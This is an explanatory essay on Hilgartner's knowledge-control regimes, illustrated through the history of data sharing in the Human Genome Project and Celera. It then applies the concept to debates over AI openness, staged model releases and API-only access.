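# Hilgartner's knowledge-control regimes, from the Human Genome Project to AI openness

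## What a knowledge-control regime is

A knowledge-control regime is an arrangement that determines who may see, use, pass on or take credit for a piece of knowledge, and what they owe to others in return. Examples include patent law, military classification, and the unwritten custom that lets the head of a biology laboratory decide when a junior colleague may talk about unpublished results. Stephen Hilgartner developed the idea in his 2017 book *Reordering Life*, drawing on fifteen years of watching scientists map and sequence the human genome.

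Those scientists worked on or around the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990. They wanted to map human DNA and then read the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy funded the American share of the work, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, funded much of the British share. From 1998 they competed with Celera Genomics, a private company led by the geneticist Craig Venter, who wanted property rights in the sequence. The public project finished in 2003.

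Hilgartner, who teaches science and technology studies at Cornell University, began fieldwork in 1988, before the Human Genome Project had formally started, and continued until it ended. In a review that shares the book's title, *Reordering Life*, the sociologist John Evans (2018) counts 190 formal interviews in addition to the ethnography and documents. Hilgartner calls the result a "prospective study", in which he recorded rival plans for organising the work before anyone knew which would fail. The method required him to disguise many people and institutions. In another review, *Reordering life*, Garcia Sancho Sanchez (2018) finds that this makes the story hard to follow in places, and notes that most of its leading figures are American.

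### The definition and its parts

Evans quotes Hilgartner, who defines a knowledge-control regime as "a sociotechnical arrangement that constitutes categories of agents ..." in a way that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge".

Agents are people and organisations in the roles that a regime gives them. Hilgartner uses the verb "constitutes" because these roles would not exist without the regime. Nobody can be a patent holder without patent law, or a referee without journals. A postdoc may know the same results as the head of the laboratory, but Hilgartner writes in *Potential Effects of a Diminishing Public Domain in Biomedical Research Data*, a chapter for the US National Academies, that in small biomedical laboratories only the head can speak for the laboratory, and a postdoc needs special permission.

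Spaces are the places where people keep or share knowledge, such as a freezer, a notebook, a conference hall or a public database. A result that a scientist accidentally reveals over dinner is in a different space from the same result on a slide in the main conference session, and what listeners may do with it differs between the two.

Objects are the things being controlled, which in Hilgartner's *Reordering Life* range from DNA samples and sequence data to plans, preliminary results and rumours. Hilgartner and Sherry Brandt-Rauf had earlier described a laboratory's output as a "data-stream", in which samples, instrument readings, tables and drafts keep turning into one another. Someone has to cut a piece out of the stream to make an object that can be handed over. Hilgartner (1997) points out in *Access to Data and Intellectual Property* that fields cut in different places because each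 has its own conventions about what makes a publishable paper.

Relationships connect agents to one another (author and reader, sponsor and grantee, collaborators, competitors) and to the objects. Entitlements are what a person may do or demand within such a relationship, and burdens are what the person must do or put up with. Regimes are called "sociotechnical" because they regulate partly through passwords, file formats and labels on test tubes. Law can create a regime, but so can informal norms and practices, as Shevlane observes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that later applied the concept to AI research.

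Hilgartner also uses the term "governing frame" for the shared scheme through which people in a regime understand their situation and decide how to act. In 1980s molecular biology, a laboratory was an independent enterprise whose head chose the problems, guarded the materials and published when ready. According to a passage that Garcia Sancho Sanchez quotes, the American genome programme built its frame around controlling a new kind of agent, the genome centre, which worked more like a factory. A funder's request for last month's data would seem intrusive under the older frame but would be ordinary supervision under the newer one.

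A jurisdiction is the area in which an institution has authority over knowledge. Laboratory heads control the bench and the freezer, editors decide what counts as a paper, and database staff decide what an entry must contain. A DNA sequence may pass through all three jurisdictions in a year, and the boundaries between them change. The staff of GenBank, the American public database of DNA sequences, could at first only ask scientists to submit their data, and scientists got little credit for doing so. Journal editors had leverage over laboratories that the database staff lacked, and they used it to support GenBank by making deposit in the database a condition of publication, starting with *Nucleic Acids Research* in 1988.

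A working scientist is therefore under several regimes at once. A geneticist with a new sequence might have to release it promptly for a funder, keep it secret for a company sponsor until lawyers have checked for anything patentable, and share credit with a collaborator. These obligations can clash. Evans points to genome project data that were "unpublished in journals but available in databases". Under the Bermuda Principles, a 1996 agreement on immediate release, anyone could download such data, write them up and get the credit, while the scientists who had produced them had no publication. Maximilian Fochler, in another review, *Reordering Life*, thinks that Hilgartner's attention to these tensions explains why some ways of organising genome research did better than others. The more successful ones did better because their promoters fitted them carefully to the regimes already in place.

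### Hohfeld's pairs

Hilgartner makes the loose term "entitlement" more precise by using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor who died in 1918. Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith, in *Hohfeld at the Crossroads*, call him a pivotal figure in legal theory. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used "right" to mean several different things, and he distinguished them by the position each leaves the other party in. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright lists the four resulting pairs of positions. The confidentiality of a therapist's consulting room, one of Shevlane's examples of a regime, can illustrate all four.

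| One party has | The other party has | Patient and therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Duty | The patient can demand that the therapist keep the session confidential, and the therapist must do so. |
| Privilege | No-right | The patient is free to tell anyone about the session, and the therapist cannot demand silence. |
| Power | Liability | The patient can sign a release that ends the therapist's duty towards, say, the family doctor. The therapist's position changes with the signature. |
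| Immunity | Disability | The patient's employer cannot sign that release, so the patient's right is safe from the employer. |

In this scheme, a right is always a claim on what somebody else does, and a privilege is the absence of a duty. Powers and immunities concern who can change the other positions, so Shevlane treats them as second-order relationships.

Once the patient has signed, the therapist has a privilege to talk to the family doctor, and the patient no longer has a right to the therapist's silence toward that doctor. The regime has changed, even though the notes haven't moved and nobody new has read them. Legislators hold a larger power over the whole arrangement, and in many places they have used it to allow or require therapists to speak up when a patient threatens somebody's life.

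For science, the most important distinction is between a right and a privilege, and saying that a laboratory "owned" a DNA clone obscures it. In the 1980s, a laboratory that had made a useful clone but had not yet published on it generally had the privilege of keeping it, because other scientists had no claim to a sample. But the laboratory had no right to stop a rival from making the same clone. A patent would have given it that right. A rule on sharing would have taken away the privilege by giving other scientists a right to a sample and the laboratory a duty to send one.

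The pairs also apply to regimes that exist to spread knowledge. Under the usual Creative Commons licence, another of Shevlane's examples, everybody has the privilege of copying a work, but the author keeps a right to credit, so users of this open material still have a duty to give it.

### Openness, ownership and the public domain

*Selective flows of knowledge in technoscientific interaction* (Hilgartner 2012) is about selective revelation, in which scientists make some knowledge available and hold some back, "often in the same act". They choose who gets it, how much, when, and on what conditions. Hilgartner rejects both the simple division into open and secret and the idea of a continuum between the two.

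The hunt for disease genes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which Hilgartner had analysed in 1997, is a good illustration. Several groups would race to find the gene behind a disease, and only one could win. Each mapped the landmarks in the region where it believed the gene lay. A group could have sent out its whole map every day by internet and courier, or hidden even the fact that it was looking. Hilgartner found nobody at the open extreme. Groups withheld their data while they worked, because a rival that combined a group's map with its own could catch up at once and might even take the lead. They published after a long delay, because they had to show funders some progress and wanted some credit in case they lost. Some published maps that nobody else could extend, by giving a publicly available clone a new name so that readers could not tell which clone it was. Many researchers thought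 this improper.

Anyone can read a published map with renamed clones, but a competitor can do almost nothing with it, so the map has no sensible place on a scale from open to secret. The scale also doesn't help to decide whether a laboratory that gives its map to one partner today is more open than a laboratory that gives it to everybody next year. A scale works well enough for one thing at a time, such as the number of recipients or the days of delay, but it works poorly when a single position has to represent all of them.

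Intellectual property is one family of knowledge-control regimes, but much control happens outside it. Hilgartner argued that even if nobody could have patented a disease gene, gene hunters would have had strong reasons to guard their maps, because the scientific reward went to whoever found the gene first. He therefore expected the prospect of profit to reduce openness most in less competitive fields, where scientists had previously had little reason to hide anything, though he did not test this. He also doubted that patents make universities more open, though people in industry might suppose they do. A company's alternative to a patent is often a trade secret, which reveals less. In a university, the hope of a patent tends to tighten control over the earlier stages of research, and Hilgartner's interviews with molecular geneticists found at least minor delays in publication while lawyers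 and university offices made decisions about patents.

Something can also have an owner and still be public in the sense that matters at the bench. Molecular biologists call an instrument "public" if any laboratory can buy it at a reasonable price, although a company probably holds the patents. According to Hilgartner, a scientist who wants to know whether a thing is public is asking something like "Can I get it? Can I use it?", and on what terms. The public domain of the lawyers, meaning whatever no one owns, is a poor guide to that. Hilgartner prefers to speak of public domains in the plural, among them journals, open databases, repositories of biological materials and open markets. He counts six ways in which they can shrink, even at a time when published data are piling up:

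1. Particular items disappear from them.
2. Scientists or institutions come to treat as proprietary what researchers used to share.
3. Items arrive late.
4. Items acquire new strings, such as limits on publication, licences with claims on later discoveries, or simply the cost of negotiating access.
5. Items are for sale, but at high prices.
6. Private holdings grow faster than public ones, so that the public share falls.

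Looking only at legal ownership would miss the delays, the prices and most of the conditions attached to the data. The most debatable item is the falling share of data that is free, which Hilgartner says only "arguably" counts. If a researcher's free data doubles in a year while a company's data quadruples, the researcher has lost nothing in absolute terms, though the gap may matter if the two are competing.

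Laboratories keep redrawing the boundary. A group takes a sequence from an open database, combines it with its own samples and produces something new that it alone controls. Hilgartner suggested, explicitly as conjecture, that if less free material were available, groups would have to rely more on private deals, whose confidentiality terms would delay or reduce what they gave back, shrinking the supply of free material further.

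### The overlap with institutional theory

The concept introduces many new terms, some of which may be unnecessary. Institutional theory, the branch of social science that studies how lasting rules, routines and shared assumptions shape what people and organisations do, already covers some of the same ground and might have served much of the same purpose with fewer new terms.

Shevlane, who is friendly to the concept, describes Hilgartner's study as "quietly informed by institutional theory" and regards the regimes as institutions, meaning persisting social structures that people can maintain or disrupt. The governing frame looks a lot like what institutional theorists already called an institutional logic. Hilgartner uses "vanguard" for the loose group of scientists who promoted and led the genome project, but the group kept splitting, and Garcia Sancho Sanchez wonders whether the word simply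 names whichever faction won. Hilgartner's 1997 account of the gene hunters also weakens the case for the concept, because it explains a lot without it. Competition and the usefulness of a map to rivals explain most of who released what and when.

But Hilgartner listed the limits of that account at the time. An analysis of strategy leaves out shared ideas of proper conduct, such as the view that renaming clones is wrong, and how people renegotiate those ideas when something new comes along. Institutional theory could supply the norms. It is probably less help with the objects, because it has no particular place for how a laboratory divides up its data-stream, or for a clone that everybody can obtain but nobody can recognise. It also doesn't require anyone to specify who can demand what from whom, as Hohfeld's pairs do. The case for fewer new terms therefore seems strong for "vanguard" and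 fairly strong for "governing frame", which a reader familiar with institutional theory could give up without losing much, but it is much weaker for the definition itself.

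## How control over genome data changed

### From copying to compulsory deposit

In the early 1980s, scientists who sequenced a piece of DNA published the sequence as a figure in a journal article, and the staff of a public database typed it into a computer. Walter Goad had set up the database at Los Alamos in 1979, and it became GenBank in 1982. Scientists had no obligations to the database. Its staff carried the whole burden of collecting the data, and anyone who wanted to compare sequences by computer had the privilege of using it.

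As sequencing got faster, GenBank's staff fell behind. Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues report in *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank* that in 1984 a sequence took more than a year on average to get from the journal into the database, at a cost of about $10 per letter. Journals had also begun to ration space for sequences, so authors left out stretches that seemed uninteresting, and these never reached the database.

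Many journal editors, who already wanted to save pages, helped the staff by adopting the deposit rule after *Nucleic Acids Research* did so in 1988. Authors now had a duty to format their data, submit them and answer for their accuracy, and editors had the power to hold up a paper until the authors complied. Readers probably gained most, because they could expect to find the data behind a new paper in the database soon after publication. By 1990 the staff were handling ten times as much data as in 1984, taking two weeks on average and spending about 10 cents per letter. Software did part of the checking, such as looking for a stop signal inside a protein-coding stretch.

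The deposit rule applied only to authors who were ready to publish, so a laboratory could still keep a sequence to itself for years. But journals already had rules on sharing before the genome project, and researchers on the nematode worm *C. elegans* had been exchanging unpublished maps for years. The computational biologist David Haussler therefore goes too far when he recalls, in the UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, that nobody had seriously discussed data sharing in biomedicine before the project.

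During the 1990s the funders of the Human Genome Project began requiring their own large sequencing centres to release data before publication. Small laboratories carried on much as before. In February 2003 GenBank held 29.3 billion letters of sequence. The NCBI, the American agency that runs it, was still taking submissions from individual laboratories alongside bulk deliveries from the centres. Release before publication therefore supplemented the journals' regime, which still applied to everyone else.

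### Sequence-tagged sites and expressed sequence tags

Laboratories had to map the genome before the centres could sequence it, and they had trouble combining their maps. Evans lists four types of map in use, each with its own kind of landmark. Many landmarks were clones, which a laboratory could use only if someone sent it a sample.

The American programme chose the sequence-tagged site as the common unit and required all participating laboratories to report their maps in it. A sequence-tagged site is a short stretch of DNA, usually a few hundred letters, that occurs only once in the genome. Anyone who knows the letters at its two ends can order the chemicals needed to test whether a sample contains it. The Americans turned down a rival European scheme designed to help laboratories communicate with one another.

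The choice of sequence-tagged sites affected control as well as convenience. A laboratory could send a site as a line of text, so the head of the laboratory that found it no longer decided who got a sample. The gene hunters' trick of renaming a clone also stopped working, because its sequence identified the site whatever its name. Funders gained a unit they could count to judge a laboratory's work. Laboratories had to convert their landmarks and lost some of the protection that incompatible maps had given them.

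The dispute over expressed sequence tags concerned ownership. When a gene is active, the cell makes a working copy of it. Scientists can turn that copy back into DNA and read a few hundred letters, which serve as the tag. The tag shows that a gene exists, but usually not what it does. Craig Venter, then at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), used machines to produce tags in large numbers. The NIH applied for patents on them in 1991 and dropped the applications in 1994.

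The main question was whether finding a piece of a gene counted as discovering the gene. Biologists had reserved most of the reward for whoever isolated a gene and worked out its function, which could take years. Patents on tags would have given rights to whoever completed an earlier, faster and more automated step. Someone who later worked out what the gene did might have needed the patent holder's permission to use that discovery commercially.

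Some of the resistance came from drug companies, which make their money from drugs and so can have good commercial reasons to want free genome data. Merck paid for a public database of tags, which Hilgartner cites as a case of a company creating a public domain. He also mentions a group of drug companies that jointly funded a public catalogue of single-letter differences between people's genomes, partly to stop other firms from monopolising it.

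### The Bermuda Principles in Hohfeld's terms

In February 1996 the project's scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed that large publicly funded centres should quickly put their human sequence into the public domain. American funders had already drawn up a rule in 1991 that gave grantees six months to do so. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* summarizes the Bermuda agreement in looser terms than its reputation suggests, calling for release "as soon as possible" and adding that some centres would release assemblies of more than 1,000 letters daily. (An assembly is a longer stretch of sequence that a computer has pieced together from overlapping fragments.) In April 1997 the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the NIH that paid for the project, set a firm 24-hour deadline for assemblies of 2,000 letters or more (NHGRI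 2003).

Suppose that a centre with a grant from the institute finishes such an assembly on a Monday. All four of Hohfeld's pairs then apply.

- **Right and duty.** The institute has a right to see the assembly in a public database by Tuesday, and the centre has a duty to put it there. A biologist elsewhere who badly wants that stretch benefits from the duty but probably can't enforce it, since the centre made its promise to the funder.
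- **Privilege and no-right.** After the deposit, the biologist is free to download and analyse the sequence, and so is a company. The centre cannot object. It has also lost its own former privilege of sitting on the data.
- **Power and liability.** The institute can change the deadline or the conditions, and the centre's position changes with them.
- **Immunity and disability.** Patents require novelty, so the centre and everybody else become unable to patent the bare sequence once it is public. Users are safe from such a patent, though somebody may still patent a particular gene after finding a use for it.

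The participants said the agreement was meant to prevent centres from "establishing a privileged position" in exploiting and controlling human sequence, and the immunity comes closest to that purpose.

The Bermuda group still allowed some exclusive claims. At a second meeting in 1997, it let centres reserve regions of the genome that they intended to sequence, for up to a year. Each region had to be at least a million letters long. A centre could reserve roughly three times as much as it had released in the previous year, so releasing more data let it claim more of the genome.

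Hilgartner explains rapid release by the needs of a large coordinated project, whose managers couldn't check quality or divide up the work if they had to wait for journal articles. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, accept this but point out that it doesn't explain why release had to be daily. They trace the daily rule to the worm researchers John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who already worked that way and pressed for it at Bermuda. They also stress that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and that countries that wanted to stay in the project had to accept the Bermuda principles. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own existing or planned policies, which conflicted with the principles.

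### Who could publish first

In December 2000, the institute told centres to release even their raw readings every week, which increased the risk that outsiders would write up the data before the centres did. Some projects were using the whole-genome shotgun method, in which machines read random fragments and a computer pieces them together into an assembly late in the work. A rule that covered only assemblies would have let these projects hold back their data for a long time.

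In return, the institute gave the producers some protection. Others could use the raw data for any purpose except publishing a whole-genome assembly or another large-scale analysis before the producers' first paper. In Hohfeld's terms, this gave the producers a right and users a corresponding duty. The protection attracted little attention until early 2002, when scientists began to argue about whether any such limit was acceptable.

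About forty people, including producers, users, database staff and journal editors, met at Fort Lauderdale in January 2003 to settle the matter. According to the primary text, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), they recognised that they could not guarantee first publication without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. They concluded that there should be "no restrictions on the use of the data". Producers kept only a "legitimate interest" in publishing their own analysis, which users should respect. Garcia Sancho Sanchez describes the result as giving the centres a first right of publication, but the primary text does not support this.

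The agreement therefore recommended replacing producers' right to publish first with an expectation that users would treat them courteously. Users would be allowed to publish first, and producers would have to accept that, with open data, some users would occasionally be discourteous. To compensate producers, the attendees suggested that they could publish a description of the project at the outset, so that users had something to cite, and that funders should pay them enough to carry out a first analysis. The next month the institute proposed a similar policy.

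An expectation can still have force if editors and referees act on it, so journals could protect data producers in a way that the database could not. Francis Collins, the institute's director, complained of papers whose authors had not produced "a single base pair" of the sequence they described. But he also said, in Genome Biology's *Revisiting Bermuda* (2003), that reviewers or editors had caught some of these papers before publication.

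The attendees confined these burdens to "community resource projects", which scientists set up specifically to make something for everyone to use. Sean Eddy, an attendee, thought the rules suited only "big expensive monopolistic projects", where funders had given a few centres most of the money. Such centres face little competition, so it seems fair to ask more of them. Another attendee, Geoffrey Duyk of the biotechnology company Exelixis, expected individual laboratories to produce data on the same scale before long. That would undermine the bargain, because a small laboratory that gives away its data early gets no near-monopoly in exchange.

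### Celera

Celera began in May 1998 as a venture between Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer. They planned to sequence the genome in three years. According to Perkin-Elmer and TIGR's *Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998), they also aimed to become "the definitive source" of genomic and related medical information. The business depended mainly on subscriptions. Citeline's *Big Foot* reports that Celera, unlike its competitors, would not demand royalties when a subscriber used the data successfully. Companies paid between $5 million and $15 million, according to Times Higher Education, and universities paid much less. About 25 companies reportedly signed up at the peak (Progress Educational Trust, *Celera to stop charging for genome data*).

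The company did not plan to patent the whole genome. Seachrist, covering a congressional hearing in June 1998 for the trade publication BioWorld, quotes Venter promising to make the sequence "unpatentable by anyone" by releasing it. But Venter said the company might patent some complementary DNAs, the copies of active genes from which scientists make expressed sequence tags.

Celera relied heavily on its rival's data. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), by Venter, Adams and colleagues, reports that Celera produced 27.27 million fragments of its own, enough to cover the genome 5.11 times. On 1 September 2000 the company also downloaded 4,443 million letters of public sequence from GenBank. After removing contaminants, its scientists used a computer to cut this sequence into 16.05 million overlapping pieces, to avoid carrying over errors from the public assembly. These pieces made up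 about 37 per cent of the fragments used in the whole-genome assembly and raised effective coverage to about eightfold.

Celera had originally planned to cover the genome ten times with its own sequencing and to release data every quarter. It halved the sequencing, partly because of the public data and an earlier success with the fruit fly. It dropped the quarterly releases because it no longer made interim assemblies.

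*Science* normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but it let Celera keep the data on the company's website. The public project published its version in *Nature*. The table compares the two sets of terms in early 2001, drawing on Smaglik (2000) and California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* for Celera's.

| | Public project's data | Celera's data under the *Science* terms |
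|---|---|---|
| Getting the data | Free to anyone over the internet | Academics could download up to a million letters a week after registering, or get everything on disc if a senior university official co-signed. Company scientists had to sign an agreement. |
| Passing them on | Allowed | Academics could not give them to competing database companies, and company scientists could not redistribute them. |
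| Publishing | Allowed, except for early large-scale analyses of the unpublished raw data | Academics could publish any discovery. |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Academics could patent and license their discoveries. Company scientists could not use the data commercially under these terms. |

At the limit of a million letters a week, downloading Celera's 2.91 billion letters would have taken about 56 years. The limit would hardly have affected a biologist interested in one gene. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute therefore called the deal "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology". Harold Varmus, a former director of the NIH, worried that academics would start asking for similar exemptions. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, replied that readers had the access they needed to check the paper, and the journal held a copy of the data in case Celera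 broke its word.

The editors of Genome Research were stricter, restating that their authors had to use a public database. Kennedy later told Russo that the arrangement was "an aberration", but would not rule out another (*Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*).

The public centres were broadly more open than Celera on redistribution and commercial use, but academics were in one respect freer with Celera's data. The centres reserved the first large-scale analysis of their raw readings for themselves, while Celera claimed no such priority. This comparison is a little unfair to the centres, because their raw data were still unpublished. Private funding did not always mean closed data, either. The White House pointed out in 2000 that some companies already released their raw data broadly.

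"Open against closed" also hides how the two regimes affected each other. Everyone, including competitors, had the privilege of using the public data, and the public project had no right to anything in return. Celera could add GenBank's data to its product, but its own terms stopped others from adding its data to GenBank. The public project considered a licence that would have put more restrictions on its data to keep them available, by obliging everyone who took them to keep them open to other users. Hilgartner told Negrea (2017), in *New book examines the genomics revolution*, that the two sides were "playing by different rules", and that Celera wanted a "quicker and dirtier" sequence that was still useful. The official tie in 2000 is therefore weak evidence of which side better achieved its own aims.

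Celera closed its subscription service in 2005. The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* reports that the company had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling access, and that it then put 30 billion letters of human, rat and mouse data into GenBank. Collins took this as evidence that nobody could still build a business on selling such basic data. He had a stake in the question because he had led the rival project, but the free data in GenBank, which grew every day, must have made subscriptions harder to sell.

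### When a regime is likely to change

Hilgartner's chapter for the National Academies explains how GenBank became possible. The account implies three conditions for a change of regime, though Hilgartner does not number them. Social or technological change has to create an opening, someone has to be able to change the incentives, as the journal editors did, and scientists have to be willing to build shared resources. In the early 2000s Hilgartner doubted that anyone could still start a sequence database by copying from journals, because many lawyers and licensing officers would first have to negotiate over ownership. Hilgartner was writing about new public databases, so applying the conditions to patents or to Celera stretches them, though it is still useful.

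In every case, there was an opening for the regime to change. Faster sequencing overwhelmed GenBank's typists, the internet made daily release practical, and new machines made both expressed sequence tags and Celera possible. But the tag patents failed and Celera's subscriptions lasted only a few years, so an opening seems to predict that people will fight over a regime, but not who will win.

Control over incentives explains the outcomes better. Journals could refuse papers and the large funders could refuse grants, and compulsory deposit, sequence-tagged sites and daily release were all widely adopted. Celera persuaded one important journal to make an exception but could not change the rules of the others. At Fort Lauderdale, the funders had much more leverage over data producers than over users, which helps to explain why producers were given firm duties while users were only asked to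 behave well. The NIH's attempt to patent sequence tags fits this explanation less well, since the NIH had plenty of leverage over biologists and still gave up. But it did not control the patent system, and many of its own scientists opposed the idea.

The evidence that data sharing depends on a willing culture is mixed. The worm researchers support the idea best, because daily release began as their custom. But most biologists ignored GenBank's requests for data until journals compelled them to comply, and Merck paid for public data even though it had strong reasons to care about intellectual property. Sharing may only require that people with leverage favour it.

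Garcia Sancho Sanchez suspects that Hilgartner's "vanguard" is just the faction that won. Venter is hard to classify. Evans places those who wanted to patent the tags inside the vanguard, whereas Garcia Sancho Sanchez calls Venter a maverick. If Venter belonged to the vanguard, it had members on both sides of the tag dispute and the Celera contest, so membership cannot explain the outcome of either. If he did not belong, it is hard to say why, except that he lost. Hilgartner's prospective method partly answers this objection, because he did not have to pick the members afterwards. But funding from the NIH and the Wellcome Trust explains the adoption of daily release better than membership of a vanguard does.

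Garcia Sancho Sanchez's other objection, that the vanguard is mostly American, matters most for the Bermuda meeting. The Wellcome Trust sponsored it, and Sulston, who argued for daily release, was British. From the United States, the principles look like a solution to a management problem, but in Germany, Japan and France they also displaced national policies on who should benefit from publicly funded research. Garcia Sancho Sanchez regards both weaknesses as minor in a rich book. That seems right for a history of the American programme, but less so for a general account of how regimes change, which especially needs to cover countries that had to accept somebody else's rules.

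## What the concept explains about AI openness, and where it falls short

### The argument about neglected risks

Genome scientists argued mostly about credit and ownership. In his thesis, Shevlane studied three knowledge-control regimes designed to reduce the harm from sharing, which he calls risk-based regimes. In the first, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. In the second, it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API, so people used the model over the internet while OpenAI kept the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In the third, AI conferences such as NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 for impact statements about the effects of their work on society.

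His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A regime can govern only what some institution can already hold back or influence. Shevlane calls this power the regime's basis for control.
2. In AI research, institutions could control when a model came out, what people did with a model behind an API, and how authors worded their papers.
3. The gravest risks may come from methods that build up across the whole field, one paper at a time.
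4. No institution controlled that build-up, so the regimes left those risks alone.
5. People partly work out what the risks of AI are while running such regimes, so risks that the regimes cannot handle also get less attention.

Surveillance is his clearest example. Late in the review process, the NeurIPS organisers searched the accepted papers for the word "surveillance". They could influence how authors wrote about the topic, but they had no way to address the large share of AI research that indirectly helps people build surveillance technology.

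The claim that control comes first holds for all three cases, but in each one people inside the field set up the regime and had to work with the power they already had. A state can start from a risk and create the power to deal with it. Shevlane's own example is the Manhattan Project, which imposed blanket secrecy to keep other countries from developing nuclear weapons. OpenAI also increased its control when it built the API. Existing control therefore limits what a regime can do at first, perhaps for years, but that control can be expanded.

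The list of things institutions could control fits the three cases but is too short for the whole field. Shevlane himself thinks companies had the strongest power over publication. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made its research "non-disclosed by default". An employer could therefore withhold a method as well as a model, though it could not stop another laboratory from finding the same method.

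The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether the gravest risks come from accumulated methods. Shevlane takes no strong position on how dangerous AI is, and says only that this accumulation "has a claim to being the most dangerous thing about AI research". He expects that when one laboratory builds AI generally more intelligent than humans, everyone else with enough computing power will be about one paper's worth of innovation behind.

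Events in 2026 support this only in part. For a time, the danger can come from one identifiable model that one company controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, the company released a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology.

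But rivals seem to reach similar capabilities at about the same time. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. Shevlane would expect this, although the companies may have got there through sheer computing power or unpublished methods rather than published papers.

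Control over a model therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on what they can do in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

The claim about attention has the weakest support. Shevlane shows fairly convincingly that the regimes neglected some risks, but much less convincingly that they made everyone else neglect them. One NeurIPS organiser told him that speculating about existential risk in the impact statements would not help, because it was not "an actionable exercise". This fits the argument well, but the organiser may also have found such risks implausible. People also discuss AI risk in many places besides conference reviews and release decisions. Some of OpenAI's staff worried about existential risk even while the company's regime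 for GPT-2 took no account of it.

If Shevlane is right about the regimes, careful case-by-case review deserves less trust than it usually gets, because reviewers can look principled by leaving out whatever they find too hard. He suggests that delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year might seem arbitrary but match the real risk better, though the delay would not be enough by itself. Shevlane would rather change the institutions, but Connor Leahy, one of his interviewees, was more pessimistic. Leahy thought that coordination on AI was "hopelessly intractable" and that researchers should instead make safe methods cheap, much as cheap solar panels can cut emissions without a treaty.

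### Moving advanced AI into a regulated industry

Shevlane tentatively proposes that companies should develop advanced AI as a regulated industry, organised around products instead of papers. They would keep new methods as trade secrets and sell access to models through APIs. A customer could even train a new model through an API without seeing the method. Governments would set safety standards and decide which capabilities companies could offer. Academics would focus less on building more capable systems and more on understanding existing ones. Companies would give them deep access to models, including copies saved at different points in training.

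This would give somebody a basis for controlling methods, which the scientific field lacks. Shevlane says he has no confident answer and acknowledges the main weaknesses. Companies may not build AI safely, and governments may not regulate them well. Academics would also have to learn enough about a model to judge its safety without learning the "secret sauce" for building it, and he does not know whether anyone can separate the two.

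He also declares a conflict of interest. On 25 April 2022 he joined DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. He had finished the draft before joining but later added to it in response to his examiners and supervisor. Alphabet could well gain from a system in which companies keep their methods secret, so readers have reason to examine what the proposal assumes about companies. His case against leaving advanced AI to an ordinary scientific field does not depend on those assumptions.

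The commercial half of the proposal has partly come about. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, cites research finding that 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight into industry and that companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023. But in a sample of about 9,250 papers with linked code, Houssard found that academic and company researchers still worked by quite different norms, so academic research has not simply turned into industrial research. Mixed teams worked more like companies and had more success with both papers and code, though this may be partly because companies choose academics who were likely to succeed anyway.

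Access for academics has not kept pace. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to question, reproduce or contest the models on which research depends. They propose a remedy similar to Shevlane's, in which universities evaluate and curate knowledge instead of competing with companies at the frontier. But they also want universities to counterbalance private interests, which is difficult when researchers need a company's permission to examine its models.

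In Hohfeld's terms, it matters whether academics would have a right to examine a model or only a privilege that the company has the power to end. Shevlane mentions that regulation could create the right by obliging companies to cooperate. Without such a duty, a researcher who publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model. Downloadable weights avoid the problem, because anyone with suitable computers can check the developer's claims without asking. This is probably the best argument for openness against the proposal, and it is strongest for models that would do little harm if misused.

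Hilgartner speculated about a broader problem in biomedicine. If proprietary deals restrict access to the data behind important public questions, outsiders cannot reanalyse or criticise those data, and people may begin to see science as "just another private interest". The worry applies fairly strongly to Shevlane's proposal, because regulators would need evidence about risk, and much of it would come from the companies they regulate. People might then take a company's warnings for marketing and its reassurances for self-defence, even when both were true.

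### Who may do what in 2025 and 2026

The table sorts four recent arrangements into privileges, duties and powers. This sorting is an interpretation, because Anthropic and the reporters who cover it don't use Hilgartner's vocabulary. The information on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the information on cryptography comes from the joint statement.

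| Object | What others may do | Conditions and limits | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under a permissive licence, such as those of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 | Run, alter, sell and pass on the model | They must keep the copyright notice. | DeepSeek for later models, but in practice nobody for copies already in circulation |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any user can work with it | Strong safeguards restrict cybersecurity and biology. | Anthropic, subject to the US government |
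| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations can use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research | They must apply through a verification programme. | Anthropic, subject to the US government |
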